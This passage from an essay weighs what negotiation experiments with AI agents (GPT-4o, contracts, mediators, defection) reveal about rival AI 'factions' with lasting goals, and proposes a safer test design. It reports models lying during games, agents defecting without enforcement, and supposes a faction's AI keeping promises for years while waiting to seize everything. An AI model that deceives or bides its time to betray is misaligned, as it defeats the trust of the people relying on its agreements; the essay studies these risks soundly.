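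People and GPT-4o earned similar totals but bargained differently. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more, sometimes five chips for one, and their partners readily accepted. The program asked for more than it offered, and other players often refused. But every group contained only people, only copies of one model or only copies of the program, so when one copy of GPT-4o was generous, another copy gained and the total barely suffered. A faction whose agent was this generous to a hard bargainer could lose a great deal. In O'Neill and colleagues' game, agents won more often when told to press for better terms, which suggests that other AI agents do make concessions under pressure.

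### What carries over to factions

An agent that maximises its own score is indifferent to its partner's score, so in this respect it resembles a faction without spite. A penalty that makes cheating unprofitable does so whether the agent's goal is to score points or to protect forests. The experiments are therefore reasonable evidence that AI agents can understand a well-enforced contract, help to write it and keep it out of self-interest.

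These experiments reveal less about agents with lasting goals. A goal in a prompt ends with the game, so the agent has nothing to protect afterwards. A faction's AI could keep its promises for years while it waited for a chance to take everything. Habits from training, such as a preference for even splits, may also have influenced these agents more than their instructions did, and a faction would have reason to train such habits out of its negotiators. The setting matters too. O'Neill and colleagues point out that playing a game was enough to make models tell lies they would refuse to tell if asked directly.

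The best results came from tests in which enforcement was honest, automatic and free. The two strongest factions may have no such enforcer above them, so the tests of repeated interaction are a better guide to what they could achieve. But in those tests, each agent saw exactly what its partner had done, and poorer monitoring would have made cheating more tempting.

The stakes were also small. In most of these games, an agent that trusted the wrong partner lost some points and could play again. O'Neill and colleagues' players could wipe each other out, but only within a game. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents spent a week negotiating for both sides in a real classified-ads marketplace for employees at the company's San Francisco office. One question was whether stronger models would have an advantage. That question also matters for factions, but employees trading with colleagues have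 much less to fear from a bad deal.

Several of the models are old. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the two language models in Qian and colleagues' main comparison, date from 2024. In Tewolde and colleagues' tests, newer models used contracts and mediators much better than GPT-4o did, but defected more without a device. As models improve, agreements between them may depend more on enforcement.

### A more informative test

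None of the studies covered here tested factions with lasting, opposed goals. Researchers could do so by training one model to value forest in a simulated basin and another to value computing power. They would first have to check that the goals last, for example by giving each model a budget to manage in an unrelated task with no score and seeing whether it still directed money towards its goal. If it didn't, the experiment would only test another assigned role.

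The two models would then negotiate over the basin, with the option of going to war. Given the odds and losses in the earlier example, both should prefer any division that gives A between 50% and 70% of the basin over war. For comparison, copies of the original model would play the same game with the two goals written into their prompts as scores. If the trained models fought and cheated about as often as the copies, the existing experiments would become much better evidence about factions. If the trained models fought more, or behaved well until a single betrayal could win them the whole basin, the existing experiments would be poor evidence.

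Later rounds could add problems that current tests leave out. One side could become stronger halfway through, the monitors could miss three breaches in four, and the enforcer could accept bribes. Researchers could also reward some models during training for beating their rivals. If this made the models spiteful, the range of acceptable divisions should shrink and wars should become more common. Researchers would need to measure results by each side's own goals, which Anantaprayoon and colleagues did not do.

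Deliberately giving the most capable AI models lasting goals that conflict with other people's would be dangerous, so researchers would have to use weaker models in a closed simulation. A more capable AI might then find ways to cheat that the weaker ones missed.
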